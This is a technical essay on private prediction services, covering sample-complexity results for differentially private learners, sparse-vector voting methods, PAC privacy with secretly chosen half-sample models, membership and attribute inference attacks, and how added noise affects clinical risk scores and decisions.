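The standard example is a threshold rule. Each case is a single number, such as a laboratory value, and the right label is "yes" if the number is at or above an unknown cut-off. Without a privacy requirement, a learner can use the lowest value labelled "yes" as its cut-off, and 29 examples are enough to get the error below 10% with 95% confidence, however many values the measurement can take.

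A private learner needs more examples when the measurement has more possible values. Naor, Nissim and colleagues (2023) summarise the known results in *Private Everlasting Prediction*. For $N$ possible values, the number of examples needed grows with $\log N$ when $\delta=0$, and with $\log^* N$ when $\delta$ is small and positive. $\log^* N$ is the number of times one must take the logarithm of $N$ to get down to 1. It is only 5 for a 64-bit number, so this growth is mostly theoretical, but over all real numbers no private learner exists. Learning privately is difficult because a useful cut-off has to lie in the gap between the "no" and "yes" examples, and this gap could be anywhere and extremely narrow.

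A single answer avoids the difficulty because the service only has to decide which side of the cut-off one case falls on. Dwork and Feldman's method sorts the examples and starts with an even chance of answering "yes". It then goes through the examples below the queried value in increasing order, multiplying the chance by roughly $e^{\varepsilon}$ for each "yes" and dividing it by the same factor for each "no", while keeping it away from 0 and 1. By their formula, about 1,300 examples reduce the average error to 10% at $\varepsilon=1$, however large $N$ is.

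Naor and colleagues proved that this advantage disappears if the service keeps answering queries indefinitely and learns nothing after its initial training. Any such predictor that stays accurate and private can be turned into a private learner that needs almost the same amount of data.

They prove this by constructing a private rule from the predictor's answers. If the predictor always used the same rule, a list of its answers for every possible case would be that rule. The list would be private because all the answers together are private. Since the predictor may change its rule over time, Naor and colleagues ask about random cases until they have covered every possible one, then pick one of the recorded answers for each case at random. On average, the list is wrong as often as the predictor's rules were. If those rules are wrong on at most a fraction $\alpha$ of cases, the list has at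 most one chance in eight of being wrong on more than $8\alpha$ of cases. Repeating the procedure with more data can make failure as unlikely as desired. For a measurement with 1,000 possible values, about 14,000 random questions are enough to build one list.

Other kinds of rule have a much larger gap than thresholds. The VC dimension of a class of rules is the largest number of cases that its rules can label in every possible way. Learning without privacy takes a number of examples proportional to this dimension. For thresholds it is 1, because no threshold can label a low value "yes" and a higher one "no". The Littlestone dimension of a class is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner by presenting cases one at a time and revealing the right label after each. For thresholds over 1,024 values it is 10, because the adversary can keep asking about the middle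 of the remaining range.

*Nearly Linear Private Learning of Littlestone Classes* (2026) shows that about $L\log L$ examples are enough to privately learn any class with Littlestone dimension $L$. In November 2026, Stemmer and Tsfadia proved in *Refuting the Log-Star Conjecture for Private Learning* that some classes need that many, even though their VC dimension is only 2. An ordinary learner can therefore learn these classes from a small, fixed number of examples, while the number a private learner needs grows without bound as $L$ increases. The same is true of a private predictor that answers unlimited queries using only its training set.

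The theorems don't contradict the clinic's success with noisy parameters, because they concern learners that must find any cut-off, however fine, and the clinic doesn't need that. The clinic's regulariser caps the length of $\theta$ at about 11.8, so two patients whose records differ by 0.001 get logits that differ by at most 0.012, and the model could not separate them sharply even without noise.

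### Paying only for close votes

When a service answers by a noisy vote among separately trained models, every vote adds to the total privacy loss under composition, so the number of models has to grow with $\sqrt T$ for $T$ questions. But on most questions the models largely agree, and one changed vote would not change the answer. The sparse vector technique, which dates from 2009, lets a service answer such questions with almost no added privacy loss.

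*The Sparse Vector Technique, Revisited* (Kaplan, Mansour and Stemmer, 2020) describes the basic version of the technique. The service compares a stream of counts with a threshold, and one record can change each count by at most 1. It adds Laplace noise of scale $2/\varepsilon$ to the threshold once, and fresh Laplace noise of scale $4/\varepsilon$ to each count. It reports "below" until a noisy count reaches the noisy threshold, then reports "above" and stops. The whole run is $\varepsilon$-differentially private, however many counts it processes.

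A single draw of noise on the threshold hides all the "below" answers. Suppose a changed record raises every count by 1. If the threshold noise had also been 1 higher, every "below" would have stayed the same. Shifting noise of scale $2/\varepsilon$ by 1 changes its probability by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon/2}$. The noise on the final "above" may also need to shift by up to 2, which adds another factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon/2}$.

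After each "above" answer, the service restarts with fresh noise, which adds to the total privacy loss. If $c$ of $m$ questions get that answer, the required dataset size grows with $\sqrt c\,\log m$, compared with $\sqrt m$ if the service answered every question separately.

In a vote, the service would ideally use no privacy budget on clear majorities, whether for "yes" or for "no". This is impossible with a single threshold, because shifting the threshold to hide the "below" answers makes the "above" answers reveal more. In *On the Privacy Properties of Variants on the Sparse Vector Technique*, Chen and Machanavajjhala (2015) examined published methods that counted neither answer against the budget and showed that they don't satisfy differential privacy for any finite epsilon.

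BetweenThresholds, a method by Bun, Steinke and Ullman, uses two thresholds and a single draw of noise. A shift in the noise that raises the lower threshold also lowers the upper one, which hides a changed vote in both the clear "no" answers and the clear "yes" answers. Only votes that fall between the thresholds add to the privacy loss.

The space between the thresholds cannot be too small, however. With $k$ models, as a share of the vote, it must be at least

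$$\frac{12}{\varepsilon k}\left(\ln\frac{10}{\varepsilon}+\ln\frac1\delta+1\right),$$

which is about $178/k$ at $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$. With the clinic's 100 models, the band would have to be wider than the whole range of possible votes. A band from 3/8 to 5/8 of the vote needs 712 models, which leaves 14 patients to train each one.

Bassily, Thakkar and Thakurta (2018), in *Model-Agnostic Private Learning via Stability*, combined the sparse vector technique with a set of separately trained models in a similar way. The amount of data their method needs grows with the square root of the number of questions on which the models disagree, rather than of all questions. If more such questions arrive than the service planned for, the patients stay protected but the answers may be poor. This works well for ordinary users, but an outsider who finds one case on which the models disagree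 can submit variants of it until the service has used up its budget.

### Learning from the questions

The theorem of Naor and colleagues applies only to predictors that learn nothing after training, so they built one that learns from the questions it receives. It works in rounds:

1. The service splits its labelled examples into groups and trains a model on each. The size of a group is proportional to the VC dimension.
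2. It answers questions by a vote, using BetweenThresholds.
3. At the end of the round, it relabels the cases it was asked about so that they fit a single rule in the class, since the noisy votes might not fit any.
4. It uses those cases as the training data for the next round, with half the permitted error so that mistakes do not build up.

The number of answers available in each round grows with the square of the number of models. Leaving out constants, 1,000 examples and a VC dimension of 10 allow 100 models and 10,000 answers. Those 10,000 cases are then used to train 1,000 models, which allow a million answers in the next round. The data grows each round as long as the initial set is larger than about the square of the VC dimension. The method works for thresholds over all real numbers, where no private learner exists.

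Later answers now depend on earlier questions, so the service has to protect the people it is asked about as well as the people in its training data. In the definition of Naor and colleagues, an attacker chooses every question but one and sees the answers to the questions they chose. The attacker must not be able to tell which of two cases the remaining question was about. This protects a patient from the service's other users, but not from somebody who sees the patient's own result.

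The construction proves that everlasting prediction is possible, but it is unusable as it stands. With its error and failure parameters at 5%, $\delta=10^{-5}$ and $\varepsilon$ just below 1, the formula in the proof gives a sample size of about $4\times10^{24}$ labelled examples, even for thresholds. The relabelling step is also too slow to compute for many classes.

The method is accurate only if every question comes from the same population as the training data. Stemmer (2024), in *Private Truly-Everlasting Robust-Prediction*, points out that a few unusual questions could spoil the data for later rounds, and adapts the method for services where only a fraction $\gamma$ of the questions come from that population. This multiplies the training data needed by roughly $1/(\alpha\gamma)$, where $\alpha$ is the error rate. With a 5% error rate and one such question in ten, the service needs about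 200 times as much data. Naor and colleagues suggest avoiding the problem by retraining on fresh unlabelled cases that the service collects itself. The clinic could use the details of its new patients.

Stemmer also found that the original method cannot quite run forever. $\delta$ must be much smaller than one over the number of people protected, who here include everyone whose details are sent in. So as the planned number of questions $T$ grows, $\delta$ has to shrink and the training data has to grow with a power of $\log T$. Stemmer solves this by giving later people ever smaller values of $\delta$, so that the total stays below a fixed limit however many people send in their details.

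For some simple classes, Stemmer found methods that are fast and need much less data. One covers rules that answer "yes" when every measurement lies within its own range. For each end of each range, the service keeps a small set of examples near the boundary. A question that falls among those examples causes some privacy loss, but the service can use the question to replace one of them, so the losses and replacements balance. The data needed grows in proportion to the number of measurements.

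Sanyal (2026), in *Private online learning and prediction for Littlestone classes*, studies services that learn the true label after each answer, as a clinic does when it finds out a year later which patients returned to hospital. If the service publishes its current model every round, the number of mistakes it must make can grow with the number of rounds. If it gives out only its answers, its mistakes can be kept under a limit that doesn't depend on the number of rounds, for any class with a finite Littlestone dimension. This is because a published model shows its answer to every possible case in every round, while a service that returns only answers can switch to a new rule unnoticed when it is handling cases on which the old and new rules agree. However, the limit is enormous, growing doubly exponentially with the square of the Littlestone dimension, and it holds only for questions fixed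 in advance.

### Guessing when the models disagree

Someone who deliberately sends difficult cases can force many close votes. *Private Prediction via Shrinkage* (Yan, February 2026) shows how to limit them. When a vote is close, the service answers at random, and from then on each group may use only rules that agree with that answer.

Suppose an outsider prepares 1,000 questions about a threshold rule and sends them regardless of the replies. A threshold can label them in at most 1,001 ways. Each random answer to a close vote has at least an even chance of ruling out half or more of the remaining labelings, so after about 20 close votes on average, only one is left. All the models then agree on every remaining question, and further answers add almost no privacy loss. In general, the number of close votes grows with the VC dimension times $\log T$.

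The random answers may be wrong, but they do limited damage. When a vote is close, some of the models already give the answer that the service picks, and each of those models fits the data well, so making the others agree adds only a little error each time.

This argument needs a fixed list of questions. An outsider who reads each reply before choosing the next question has no such list, so nobody can count the ways to label it. Yan found another argument for linear classifiers, which answer "yes" when a weighted sum of $d$ inputs reaches a cut-off. If some models put a case above the cut-off and others put it below, a model in between puts it exactly at the cut-off. After each close vote, the service keeps only the models that put the case exactly there. This removes one dimension from the set of possible models each time, so after at most $d+1$ close votes only one model is left.

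### How the cost depends on who asks

Yan collects the best known results for different kinds of questioner. In the table, $V$ is the VC dimension and $T$ is the number of questions. The formulas omit constants, some logarithms, and the dependence on accuracy and epsilon.

| How the questions arise | Labelled examples needed | Example at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| The questioner reveals all of them before the first answer | $V\log T$ | a hospital sends one list of patients |
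| They come from the same population as the training data | $V^{1.5}$, or $V^2$ to protect queried people too | ordinary referrals |
| The questioner fixes them in advance but reveals them one at a time | $V^{3.5}\log^{3.5}T$ | an outsider works through a prepared list of odd cases |
| The questioner reads each reply first, and the models are linear classifiers | $d^{5.5}\log T$ | an outsider probes a linear model |
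| The questioner reads each reply first, and the models are of any other kind | $V\sqrt T$ | an outsider probes a neural network |

The last row is ordinary composition over votes. A service can avoid composition by training a private model if the class has a small Littlestone dimension, but nobody has found a better general method. Yan lists finding one as an open problem, along with protecting the queried people when the questions are hostile.

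A hostile questioner does not break the privacy guarantee in any of these cases. BetweenThresholds stays private even when each question depends on earlier answers, as long as the service stops after a planned number of close votes. It has not been proved to stay private if the service continues past that number.

The newer results improve on composition only at a very large scale. Even for $V=1$ and ignoring constants, $\log^{3.5}T$ is larger than $\sqrt T$ until $T$ reaches about two billion. For a linear classifier with 20 inputs, $d^{5.5}$ is 14 million, while the clinic has 10,000 patients.

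*Private Online Release of Adaptive Linear Queries* (2026) finds that, for counts and similar statistics, answering questions that depend on earlier replies takes little more noise than answering questions fixed in advance. It is unknown whether the same is true of predictions.

### Labels and scores

All the results in the table are about hard labels, and most assume that some rule in the class is always right. But no rule can predict with certainty who will return to hospital. This is no longer a serious obstacle for a single private answer. When no rule is perfect, Dwork and Feldman's general method needs about $V/(\varepsilon\alpha^3)$ examples to come within $\alpha$ of the best rule's error rate. *Private Realizable-to-Agnostic Transformation with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity* (2025) reduces this to about $V/(\alpha\varepsilon)+V/\alpha^2$. With $V=10$, $\alpha=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=1$,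 the number of examples falls from 80,000 to 4,200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Bassily and colleagues extended their method to scores between 0 and 1. They divide the range into small steps and check whether the models agree to within one step. An answer uses almost none of the privacy budget if the models agree on a score close to 0 or 1. For scores in between, the point of agreement isn't known in advance, and finding it uses some of the budget. The method therefore suits a service, such as a fraud detector, that is nearly certain about most cases. The clinic's typical patient has a risk of 25% or 30%, so almost every answer would use some of the budget.

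## Noise set by how much a prediction actually varies

Suppose the clinic trains 128 models, each on a different random half of its patients, and all 128 give a case the same label. Anybody who sees that label learns nothing about which half the clinic used to produce it. Differential privacy can exploit such agreement only with a useful worst-case limit, which most models lack. PAC privacy drops the worst case. The organisation draws its secret dataset at random from a known set of possibilities, measures how much the answer varies across them, and adds noise in proportion. (The initials stand for "probably approximately correct", a phrase from learning theory.)

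### A secret drawn at random

*PAC Privacy* (Xiao and Devadas, 2022) defines privacy through a game. An organisation draws a dataset $X$ from some distribution, computes an answer $M(X)$ and publishes it. The attacker knows the distribution and the procedure and has unlimited computing power, but does not know which dataset was drawn. The organisation decides what counts as a successful guess. Success could mean identifying the whole dataset, determining whether one person is in it, or estimating a salary to within 1,000, an example from *PAC Privacy and Black Box Privatization* (Xiao and Devadas, 2025).

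Let $p_0$ be the baseline and $p$ the success rate with the answer. For any attack that beats the baseline,

$$p\ln\frac{p}{p_0}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-p_0}\;\le\; I(X;M(X)).$$

The right-hand side is the mutual information between the dataset and the answer, which is the average amount by which the answer reduces uncertainty about the dataset. It is measured here in nats, each about 1.44 bits. The inequality holds because the attacker computes the guess from the answer, and computation can't add information about the dataset. With a 50% baseline, 0.11 nats limits the attacker's success rate to 73%, and 0.69 nats or more would allow certainty. When the mutual information $I$ is small, the limit is roughly 50% plus $\sqrt{I/2}$.

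If the exact answer has variance $v$ across the possible datasets, Gaussian noise with variance $v/(2b)$ is always enough to keep the mutual information under a budget $b$. The organisation can estimate $v$ by drawing many datasets and running its software on each, without analysing how the software works. For an answer made of several numbers, the noise is larger in the directions in which the answer varies more. *Residual-PAC Privacy* (Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2025) points out that the formula often gives more noise than necessary.

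Suppose one case's risk score varies across random halves of the clinic's records with a standard deviation of 0.01. A budget of 0.11 nats, which limits membership inference to 73%, then requires noise with a standard deviation of 0.021. The clinic's proof about its regularised model gives the same limit with Laplace noise whose standard deviation is only 0.007. PAC privacy therefore doesn't help a small, well-behaved model, because it has to hide the effect of exchanging thousands of records, while differential privacy has to hide the effect of only one. PAC privacy is more useful for neural networks and other models whose worst case nobody can calculate.

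### One real model and 127 others

Zhu and colleagues turn this idea into a prediction service. They build 128 random subsets of the available records, with each record in exactly 64 of them, and train one model on each subset. They fix the random seeds so that the models differ only because of their data. Then they pick one subset at random and keep the choice secret. Since each record is in half of the subsets, an attacker starts with a 50% chance of guessing whether a given record is in the secret one. The model trained on that subset answers every query, and the service uses the other 127 models to measure how much the answer varies.

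The service encodes the real model's label as a list, with 1 for the chosen class and 0 for the rest. It adds noise to the list and returns the class with the highest value. If all 128 models agree, the variance is zero, so the service adds no noise.

An attacker learns a little from each reply, so the service has to allow for what the attacker already suspects. Suppose the real model could be any of 128, of which 127 answer "no" to a query and one answers "yes". If the attacker thinks all 128 are equally likely, the answer's variance is 0.0078. If earlier replies have raised the attacker's suspicion of the model that answers "yes" to 50%, the variance is 0.25. Noise set for the smaller variance would then leak about 32 times the budget. The service therefore keeps a running estimate of what an ideal attacker would believe, updates it by Bayes' rule after each reply, and uses it to set the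 next noise.

With this adjustment, $T$ replies reveal at most $Tb$ in total, even if the attacker chooses each query after reading the earlier replies. The total is the sum of the information each reply adds to those before it, and each reply adds at most $b$. Earlier rules for a secret that stays the same across queries either let the total grow with the square of the number of replies or required enough noise for the worst case.

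Zhu and colleagues' tightest budget is $b=2^{-32}$ nats per answer. A million answers use a total of 0.00023 nats, which limits membership inference to 51.08% success. The service could give about 477 million answers before the limit reached the 73% that $\varepsilon=1$ allows.

### How accurate the labels are

The table gives the percentage of correct labels on new cases.

| Task | Model trained on all records | Model trained on half, no noise | Private labels, $b=2^{-32}$ |
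|---|---|---|---|
| Income above \$50,000 (census) | 87.4 | 87.2 | 85.8 |
| Will a bank's client open a deposit | 92.0 | 91.7 | 90.3 |
| Photographs, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 97.4 | 95.8 | 87.8 |
| Photographs, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 84.0 | 77.8 | 56.1 |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 87.1 | 85.1 | 69.1 |
| News articles, 4 topics | 91.6 | 90.4 | 79.3 |

Beyond a certain point, tightening the budget barely lowers accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the service's accuracy was 87.90% at $b=2^{-16}$ and 87.79% at $2^{-32}$. When the models disagree, the noise at $2^{-32}$ is about 46,000 times the spread of their votes, so the reply is close to a random pick among the labels that some model chose, and more noise can't make it worse. Random replies to a yes/no question are right half the time, so the 16 points lost on film reviews mean that the models disagreed on at least 32% of them.

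Zhu and colleagues also attacked their own CIFAR-10 service. Their attacker knew all 128 subsets and models, submitted the training photographs as queries, and made the best possible inference from up to a million replies. At $2^{-32}$ it did no better than chance. At $2^{-16}$, where the formula guarantees no protection after a million queries, it was right 65% of the time, and at $2^{-12}$ it identified essentially every member after 600,000 queries. Queries designed for the attack might reveal more, but the 51.08% limit applies to them too.

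They then compared their method with PATE's noisy voting. They held both to a 73% limit on membership inference and let the voting method use whichever number of models worked best, at no privacy cost. As the planned number of queries grew, voting sank to random guessing on all six tasks, while their own accuracy levelled off. The comparison is somewhat hard on voting, since they did not use the accounting that charges less for near-unanimous votes. (They wanted a total fixed in advance, which that accounting can't give.)

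The gap with private training was also large. The best published accuracy without outside data is 72.3% for CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon=1$ and 43.3% for CIFAR-100 at $\varepsilon=3$. But a privately trained model can be published and queried indefinitely, and its epsilon limits much more than membership inference.

### A model trained on the private answers

Because of post-processing, the answers can also be used to train a second model that anyone may query without limit. Zhu and colleagues sent 210,000 public photographs from a different collection to their CIFAR-10 service and collected the noisy labels, only 59% of which were right.

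The service can use the amount of noise it added to each answer to filter out most of the errors. It keeps a label only if the noisy list of values would be very unlikely under every other label. With such a tight budget, this in effect keeps only the cases where the 128 models agreed. About 40% of the labels were kept, and over 95% of those were right.

A new network trained from scratch on the surviving photographs classified 91.86% of CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly, compared with 87.79% for the service it was distilled from. The limit on membership inference was 50.49%. With 5,000 photographs instead of 210,000, accuracy was 64%. Private training that starts from a model built on public images reaches 94.7% at $\varepsilon=1$, so distillation is a few points less accurate but limits this one attack much more tightly. It also needs many unlabelled cases that resemble the private ones,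 which a clinic may not have.

### Why scores fare so much worse than labels

All these results are for hard labels. Zhu and colleagues also added the noise to the confidence scores and counted how often the class with the highest noisy score was right.

| Budget per answer | Answers before the membership limit reaches 73% | Census income: from scores | Census income: labels | CIFAR-10: from scores | CIFAR-10: labels |
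|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2^{-4}$ | 1 | 87.16% | 87.15% | 95.79% | 95.71% |
| $2^{-8}$ | 28 | 86.59% | 86.68% | 93.80% | 93.52% |
| $2^{-12}$ | 454 | 74.72% | 85.92% | 45.73% | 88.35% |
| $2^{-16}$ | about 7,000 | 65.55% | 85.86% | 35.86% | 87.90% |
| $2^{-32}$ | 477 million | 50.16% | 85.84% | 33.41% | 87.79% |

At loose budgets, scores and labels are equally accurate. At the tightest budget, the noisy scores for census income are no more accurate than a coin toss, while the labels have lost little more than a percentage point of accuracy. Two models trained on different halves of the data might score the same person 0.93 and 0.95. Both give the same label, so the label needs no noise. But the scores differ a little on nearly every case, and the noise is a multiple of that difference, 11 times at a budget of $2^{-8}$ and 46,000 times at $2^{-32}$.

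Accuracy also makes the scores look better than they are at the loosest budgets, because it measures only whether the top class was right. At $2^{-8}$, a risk of 25% that varies by 0.01 across halves gets noise with a standard deviation of 0.11, so the clinic would typically report a risk between 14% and 36%. That budget lasts for 28 answers.

Unanimous labels at the 50% cut-off are no more useful than unanimous votes for deciding whom the clinic should phone. The clinic could use a 25% cut-off instead. The models would then agree on nearly every patient with a risk below 21% or above 29%, and the patients in between would get random labels.

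### Whether the assumptions hold

Mutual information is an average, so, like the weaker definition of Izzo and colleagues, it can hide a rare but severe disclosure. A procedure that revealed the secret choice of subset once in 21,000 runs, and otherwise nothing, would use 0.00023 nats, the same as Zhu and colleagues' million answers. They describe their limit as matching $(0.04,10^{-5})$ differential privacy, but that guarantee would allow such a disclosure only once in 100,000 runs. *Quantification of privacy loss (Q)*, a section of Desfontaines's thesis on definitions of privacy, notes that critics thought an earlier definition based on mutual information was too weak for the same reason.

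Guarantees that assume a distribution for the data can also fail when the attacker knows more than the distribution. *The Pitfalls of Average-Case Differential Privacy* (Steinke and Ullman, 2020) gives an example in which the assumed distribution is exactly right. Each of 1,000 patients has 100,000 random yes/no genetic markers and one secret yes/no label, all coded as $\pm 1$. An analyst may ask for a weighted sum of the correlations between the markers and the label. If the weights are unrelated to the data, one patient typically changes the sum by about 300, so noise of that size looks sufficient. But an attacker who knows one patient's markers can use them as the weights. That patient then contributes $+100{,}000$ or $-100{,}000$, depending on the secret label, while the other patients' contributions add up to random noise of only about 10,000, so the sum reveals the label.

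Zhu and colleagues' service avoids this problem. It measures how much the prediction varies for the actual query on the actual records, and it assumes the attacker has all of those records. The 50% baseline is also known, because the service itself tosses a coin to decide which subset to use.

It does assume that the attacker learns about that choice only from the replies. There are only 128 candidate subsets, so an attacker who knew which patients each one contained, and learned from a staff member whether ten particular patients were in the training data, could usually work out which subset was used. The attacker would then know whether each of the other patients was in the training data.

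### What this means for a hidden attribute

Zhu and colleagues assume an attacker who knows every candidate record in full, including the entry for past treatment, but not which half of the records the service used. The 51.08% limit therefore does not apply to inferring the hidden attribute.

This gap matters in practice because the noise itself depends on the records. Suppose the clinic runs a neural network that memorises odd cases, and a model answers some query "will return" only if it trained on this patient's record with past treatment marked "yes". If the patient never had the treatment, all 128 models answer "will not return", the service adds no noise, and every repeat gets the same reply. If the patient did have it, the 64 models trained on the record disagree with the other 64, and each reply is equally likely to be either answer. Ten replies of "will not return" are certain in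 the first case and have a 1 in 1,024 chance in the second. The attack works whether or not the real half contains the patient, and it uses a negligible part of the budget. An outsider could use the same method to find out whether the clinic holds any record of a particular person.

To protect the attribute, the clinic would have to treat it as the secret, which Xiao and Devadas's framework allows. Their bound still holds for an attacker with extra knowledge, provided the baseline and the mutual information account for it. An attacker who has the other 9,999 records only needs to distinguish between the two candidate models. If these score a case 0.2500 and 0.2507, and the attacker gives one of them a 10% prior probability, the score's standard deviation is 0.0002. At $b=2^{-8}$, the noise then needs a standard deviation of only 0.0024.

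But the clinic has 10,000 patients to protect. It would have to retrain once for each of them with the entry reversed and use the largest gap. The size of the noise would then depend on the real records, which itself leaks information. The 10% starting probability is also less certain than the 50% in the half-sampling scheme, because the clinic doesn't decide by coin toss who has been treated. An outsider may have reason to start higher, and the same noise then protects less.

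The clinic could remove that dependence by always calculating with 50%, where the variance of a yes/no entry is largest. The noise would then be scaled to the most that one person's entry can change the answer. This is nearly differential privacy again, except that the clinic would have measured the limit on one dataset instead of proving it for all datasets. Steinke and Ullman expect that, in general, the fewer assumptions an organisation makes about the attacker, the closer it comes to the worst-case definition.

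In *Predictability as a Fine-Grained Measure for Privacy*, Lu and Sridharan (2026) have the organisation specify a sensitive question, such as whether somebody smokes, and what the attacker already holds, such as the records on one stolen server. They measure how much better the attacker can predict the answer for a random person outside the stolen records after seeing the model. This measure captures leaks that differential privacy does not capture. For example, if the stolen records contain few smokers and a differentially private statistic shows that smoking is common, the attacker learns that many of the remaining people smoke. However, the measure averages over everyone whose record is still unknown, so it could miss serious harm to one person. Lu and Sridharan prove that a strong guarantee under either measure can coexist with a weak one under the other.

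### Generated text

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so a single reply may involve hundreds of predictions. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani extended Zhu and colleagues' method to this setting in September 2026. They used the public model GPT-2 and a private collection of 2,048 Wikipedia articles and 16 planted records. For each of 128 half-samples, they trained an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that adjusts the public model's output without changing its original parameters.

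For each token, the public model proposes 200 candidates and each of the 128 adapted models votes for one. The service adds noise to the real model's vote based on how much the votes differ, and releases only the winning candidate. Sampling, which makes text less repetitive, would create disagreement if each model drew its own random numbers, so all 128 share the same ones. Without sampling, all 128 models chose the same candidate for 83% of tokens, and those tokens needed no noise.

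The public model predicted the next token correctly 38.2% of the time, and a version trained on all the private articles did so 43.9% of the time. The private service reached 42.4% at $2^{-32}$ nats per token, 74% of the gain. Picking randomly among disputed tokens did little harm, because when the models disagreed and one of them had the correct token, the majority was right only about half the time. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani could estimate the actual leakage because there are only 128 possible secrets, and it was about 17% of what the accounting recorded.

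Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani compared their service with PMixED, an earlier differentially private method. PMixED trains its models on separate parts of the data and shifts their predictions towards the public model, moving them further when the privacy budget must cover more tokens. Under the same 73% limit on membership inference, the new method kept 98% of its unprotected models' gain at every length from 100 to a million tokens. PMixED kept at most 56% at 100 tokens and between 1% and 3% at a million, by which point it was answering most queries with the public model alone. The comparison used their own version of PMixED on a small collection, with at most 32 models instead of the 80 its designers used. PMixED also gives a stronger guarantee than the new method.

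The planted records tested whether the service would reveal memorised text. None of the adapted models memorised them, even when a record appeared 64 times, so the researchers forced the 64 models whose data included a record to complete it perfectly. Without noise, anyone could tell from the output whether the real model was one of the 64. At $2^{-16}$ nats per token, the output gave no detectable sign of this. Yet the service produced the secret completion about half the time, whether or not the real model had memorised it, because half the models voted for it and the noise made the result random. An attacker who already knew the text learned nothing about whether the real model had memorised it, which is all the guarantee promises, but an attacker who did not know the text could read it in the output.

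Differentially private methods for text limit this kind of disclosure. *InvisibleInk* (Vinod, Pillutla and Thakurta, 2025) protects documents, such as medical notes, that a language model consults while it writes. For each token, the model runs once with each document and once with none. The method caps how far each document can shift the public model's preferences, averages the shifts, and draws the token at random. Earlier work capped the preferences themselves, which mostly reflect general knowledge of language. The shifts have about a tenth of the spread, so the same privacy and quality take about an eighth of the computing, though still several times that of ordinary generation. If the whole text satisfies $\varepsilon=1$ with negligible delta, a string that the model would write once in a million times without a given document can appear at most about three times in a million with it.

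## What the noise costs the people who use the scores

The noise on a clinic's risk scores protects the patients whose records trained the model, but its drawbacks fall on the patients being scored and the doctors who treat them. Noise can turn a correct label into a wrong one, make a probability less accurate, or move a patient's score across the threshold at which the clinic would act. These effects may be worse for some groups than for others. A method can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. In the 2026 tests of PAC privacy, for example, labels stayed accurate at privacy budgets that ruined the scores.

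### What noise does to a probability

The Brier score measures how accurate a probability is. It is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the patient returned to hospital and 0 if not, so lower is better. Suppose the model's score is $p$, the outcome is $y$, and the service reports $p+Z$, where the noise $Z$ has mean zero and variance $v$ and is independent of the outcome. Then

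$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p+Z-y)^2\big]=(p-y)^2+2(p-y)\,\mathbb{E}[Z]+\mathbb{E}[Z^2]=(p-y)^2+v .$$

The middle term is zero because the noise averages zero. The noise therefore raises the Brier score by exactly its variance, regardless of the patient's risk or the quality of the model.

Laplace noise of scale $b$ has variance $2b^2$, which adds to a score's expected squared error. For one answer at $\varepsilon=1$, the clinic's noise has a scale of 0.005 and adds 0.00005. For ten answers, basic composition raises the scale to 0.05, which adds 0.005. Both amounts are small compared with the error that no model can avoid. If a patient's true risk is 25%, a perfect score still has an expected squared error of $0.25\times0.75=0.1875$.

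Some noisy scores fall below 0 or above 1, and the clinic will clip them to that range. Clipping can only reduce the squared error, because the outcome always lies between 0 and 1, but it biases the scores. With noise of scale 0.05, a patient whose true risk is 1% gets a clipped score of 3% on average, because clipping cuts off the large negative errors and keeps the positive ones.

Noise on the logit never needs clipping, but it pulls the average score towards 50%, and more strongly as the noise grows. For 1,000 answers at a total $\varepsilon$ of 1, the clinic's logit noise has a standard deviation of 2.4. A patient with a 1% risk then gets an average score of about 6%. For a patient with a 25% risk, the expected squared error rises from 0.19 to 0.30, which is worse than the 0.25 the clinic would get by reporting 50% for everybody.

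A doctor can partly correct for the noise. Suppose patients' true risks average 25% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the noise has a scale of 0.05. A reported 45% is more likely to be a lower risk that the noise raised than a higher risk that it lowered. The best simple correction moves each score a third of the way back to the average, so 45% becomes 38%, and the added squared error falls by a third. This correction is post-processing, so it causes no further privacy loss as long as the average and the spread come from figures that are public or already privacy-protected.

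### Decisions near a cut-off

Suppose the clinic phones everyone whose score is above 20%. That cut-off makes sense if failing to phone a patient who then returns to hospital is four times as bad as phoning one who would have stayed well. If a patient's risk is 25% and the noise has a scale of 0.05, the clinic fails to phone them when the noise is below $-0.05$, which happens with probability $\tfrac12e^{-0.05/0.05}\approx18\%$. Of 1,000 such patients, the clinic would fail to phone about 184, and about 46 of those would return to hospital.

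The harm depends on how far the patient is from the cut-off. In this table, the unit of cost is one unnecessary call.

| True risk | Chance that noise puts it below 20% | Average cost of not phoning | Expected cost of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | 41% | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 25% | 18% | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 30% | 7% | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| 40% | 1% | 1.00 | 0.01 |

Most wrong decisions involve patients close to the cut-off, for whom the choice hardly matters. The expected harm is highest for patients exactly one noise scale from the cut-off, such as the one at 25%. With the noise for a single answer, that patient would miss the call about once in 44,000 times.

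The noise matters much less to someone who uses many scores together. The average of 100 scores with this noise is off by about 0.7 percentage points, so a manager planning next month's beds would barely notice it. This holds only when the noise is drawn separately for each score, since noise in the model's parameters shifts the scores of similar patients together.

### Noise in the answers against noise in the model

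Facebook AI's *Private prediction methods* (2020) describes work by van der Maaten and Hannun, who were then at the lab, as the first systematic study of the main techniques in realistic settings. They compared five techniques: adding noise to the finished parameters, adding a random term to the training objective, adding noise at every training step (DP-SGD), adding noise to the logits, and taking a noisy vote among separately trained models.

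They first trained linear models on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and repeated each experiment 100 times. At $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=0$, voting among 256 models gave the most accurate labels when the service gave few answers. Beyond about 80 answers, adding a random term to the training objective did better. At $\delta=10^{-5}$, that method and DP-SGD did at least as well as voting for any number of answers.

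Adding noise to the logits did poorly throughout. This is unsurprising because giving 100 answers on these terms would require Laplace noise of scale 2, even on the clinic's logits.

Voting worked well with small training sets because averaging many models reduces overfitting. Methods that add noise to the model gained more from extra data; van der Maaten and Hannun tested this with up to a million generated digits. These methods also did better with fewer input features, because fewer parameters then need noise.

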